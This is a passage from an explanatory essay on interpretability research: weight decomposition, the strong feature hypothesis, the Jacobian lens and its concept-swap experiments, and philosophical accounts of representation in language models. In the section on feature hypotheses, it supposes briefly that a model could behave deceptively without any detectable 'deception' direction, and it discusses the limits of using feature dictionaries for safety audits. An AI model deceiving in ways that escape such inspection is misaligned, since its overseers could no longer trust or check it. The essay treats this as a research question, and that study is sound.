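When the matrix multiplies an activation vector x, the first component computes the weighted sum v₁ · x and writes the result along the direction u₁. The method looks for components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with the model needing only a few of them for any one input. In the network that computes 3x + 2y, the weight matrix is the single row (3, 2). It has one component, which computes 3x + 2y, and the parabola doesn't appear.

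Each v is a linear readout, as advocates of readout use the term, but it is part of the network. A component is part of a layer's actual computation, whereas a probe shows what a later layer could compute.

Apollo Research reports that an early version of the method largely separated the mechanisms in toy networks, but needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some of them together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a newer version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It splits the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 components, of which only about 10,000 play a noticeable role. On average, the model needs 205 of these, or about 2%, at each position in a text. The method also works on attention layers, which SAEs have struggled with.

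These figures show that the decomposition is sparse, but someone still has to work out what the 205 components do together. The researchers think the approach is more or less ready for larger models. Llama 3.1 8B, used in many of the manifold experiments, is more than a hundred times the size of the model they decomposed.

Starting from the weights doesn't remove the need for data either. The method uses a sample of text to decide which components matter, so a component that plays no role in processing that sample will look unimportant. Weights are also unlabeled. Someone could know exactly how a classifier separates A from B without knowing whether it is safe, because that depends on what A and B are.

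*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) brings the two approaches together. It describes a component by what it reads, what it writes and when it takes part, and writes the layer's output as

g₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + g₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …,

where each g depends on the text and is zero when the component plays no part. On this account, even a complete list of weight components says little about a model without the activations they work on.

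### Whether every computation has a feature

Some interpretability research proceeds as if a large enough dictionary of features would fully describe a model. This assumes what critics call the strong feature hypothesis, that all of a network's computation breaks down into feature directions, each with one fixed meaning that people can understand in isolation. This hypothesis goes further than the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which allows for directions that nobody can interpret. If it were true, a safety team could check every entry in the dictionary.

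One objection is that a variable may make sense only as part of a procedure. A program that repeats a step five times keeps a counter that corresponds to nothing in its input or output. Someone who hadn't read the loop would struggle to say what the counter was for. The 14 that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama for "six months after August" is a mild example, since it appears in neither the question nor the answer.

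Other knowledge may have no direction of its own. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can represent something tacitly, through its dispositions to act. A chess program might store no rule for how knights move and still never move one illegally, because many small mechanisms together produce only legal moves. It might also prefer one move to another because a long search found that the move led to better results. A decoder could find the preference, but the reason would exist only in the search as a whole. By the same argument, a model could behave deceptively without having a direction for deception.

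Even a correctly labelled direction that is active on Arabic text shows only where the model represents that the text is Arabic, not whether it recognised the alphabet or the grammar. The label can also depend on which texts one examines. In small models, some directions track whether a noun is singular or plural in one kind of sentence, but seem to represent something more specific in the texts that activate them most strongly.

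Few people defend the strong hypothesis once it is stated in full, and defenders of SAEs don't need it, because a direction only has to be useful. We can predict what a calculator will do by thinking about arithmetic, however its circuits represent numbers. Similarly, a direction that reliably predicts and controls a model's refusals is useful even if it isn't one of the model's natural parts. This is a good defence of using features to find particular things in a model, but not of using a dictionary to show that something is absent. Showing absence would require the dictionary to have an entry that people can recognise for every important computation.

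### Words the model is ready to say

SAE labels come from people or from another model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses a method called the Jacobian lens, in which the labels are words from the vocabulary of the model being studied, and that model's wiring determines how to read them.

The method measures what happens at the last layer if one slightly changes the activations at an earlier layer. For small changes the relationship is linear, so a matrix can describe it. The researchers calculated this matrix for many positions in 1,000 texts, including the effects on later tokens, and averaged the results to get one matrix J per layer. The lens then scores each word w for an activation vector h as roughly

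score(w) = u_w · Jh,

where u_w is the word's row in the unembedding matrix. A high score means that, on average across contexts, the activations make the model more likely to say the word, now or later. The averaging is meant to separate a general readiness to say a word from its use in one particular sentence.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component of the activations with an "ant" component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the expected answer for 70% of 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and for 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

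The same swap can also work across different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words.

Lens vectors are chosen for their effect on words, so comparing them with the rest of the representation is more informative than showing that they affect words. The researchers built an activation vector for a concept without using the lens, then split it into a part made from a few lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and swapped one part or the other at equal strength. Swapping the lens part moved the new word into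 the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. As in Lampinen and colleagues' networks, a small share of the variance had a large effect.

Some tasks don't use this readout, even when the label can be decoded. When researchers gave the model a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whatever task they set. After they swapped that label for "French", the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

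The division was even sharper when the model counted characters. When it only had to break lines in the right place, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the breaks. When it had to report a line's length, numbers appeared and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model must have a count in both cases, because it couldn't wrap the text without one. The heads that detect the end of a line read that count in one format, but the parts of the model that report it seem to need another. The question of whether "the model" reads a representation is therefore too vague, because it may be read by only some parts of the model.

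The researchers acknowledge several limits of the lens. It can name only single-token concepts, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate. The lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and some later ones make no sense to people. The researchers also constructed the average matrix J, which the model never applies. The readout comes from the model's wiring, but no single part of the model performs it.

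The main experiments used Anthropic's own models, so an outside test is especially valuable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes one in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. He and two colleagues applied the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They reproduced the multilingual results and found that swaps weakly affected what the model reported. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda thinks may be because he and his colleagues made errors or because the model was weaker.

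The results on two-step questions matter more, but they were mixed. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer. This counts against the explanation that the vector for "France" already contains some of "Paris", so that swapping countries just swaps answers. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked at least as well as swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy. He is still convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate steps, and regards the lens as an easy but imperfect way to inspect it, better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

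The title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, point out that the brain's workspace should have its own type of neuron, whereas the lens vectors use the same units as everything else. Whether or not the comparison holds, the swaps are good evidence that several parts of the model read "spider" or "France" in the same format.

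### What philosophers count as representation

In their commentary on Brette, Santoro and colleagues argued that coding is not enough to guide the building of an AI that pursues goals in a changing world. This claim is about how to design such systems, and it could be true even if researchers find codes in a system after training.

Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that more than one thing can carry content in these systems. Directions can carry it, and so can relations between activation vectors. The weights also store some content, which is distinct from the content of the vectors passing through the model. In Mallory's view, a relation between two vectors can represent a relation between two things only if the system has an operation that uses the relation between the vectors. Adding dimensions along which activations vary therefore doesn't let the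 system represent anything more if no operation is sensitive to them.

The way transformers compare tokens is a useful reply to Brette's claim that neural responses only instantiate the relations among them. A brain tracking head direction is never in two of its states at once, but a transformer given a prompt with both "Monday" and "Thursday" has an activation vector for each, and its attention heads can compare the two. Mallory contrasts this with older recurrent networks, which compress everything into one vector and have no operation for comparing tokens.

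By this standard, the model represents how a character count relates to a line width, because its boundary heads compare the two. The case is weaker for the ring of days, which a researcher draws by averaging over hundreds of separate prompts. The model may compare a few of the days in any one text, but it never has the whole ring available at once.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) focuses on features and compares them to human concepts. Its main example is the Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responds to photographs and to descriptions in many languages, and is strongly active only when the bridge is present. Beckmann and Queloz accept that this shows only a correlation. Following other philosophers, they add that for a feature to represent something, it must play a causal role in the model's behaviour towards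 that thing, and the model must exploit the feature in a way that explains the model's success.

They also ask what would make a feature's activity wrong, since one can misapply a concept. Drawing on work by Mollo and Millière, they answer that training selects internal states for what those states contribute, much as evolution selects organs. If training kept a state because it tracked the bridge, then tracking the bridge is its function, and activity in response to a different bridge is an error. Because the content depends on the system's own history, no experimenter has to supply the standard, and this account comes closer than any decoder to meeting Brette's second condition.

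Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding. The lowest is concepts, the second is connections between concepts, such as the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball, and the third is principles that replace many memorised facts. They think language models show signs of all three, alongside many shallow rules of thumb.

Their evidence that the model exploits the bridge feature falls short of their own criteria. When researchers forced the direction to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the direction can control the output, but only at a strength the model never reaches by itself. If the model could no longer answer questions about the bridge after researchers removed the direction at its ordinary strength, that would be better evidence that the model normally relies on it. Training also rewarded the model only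 for predicting text, so a critic could say that the feature's function is to track talk of the bridge. Selection alone doesn't settle whether the feature represents the bridge or talk of it.
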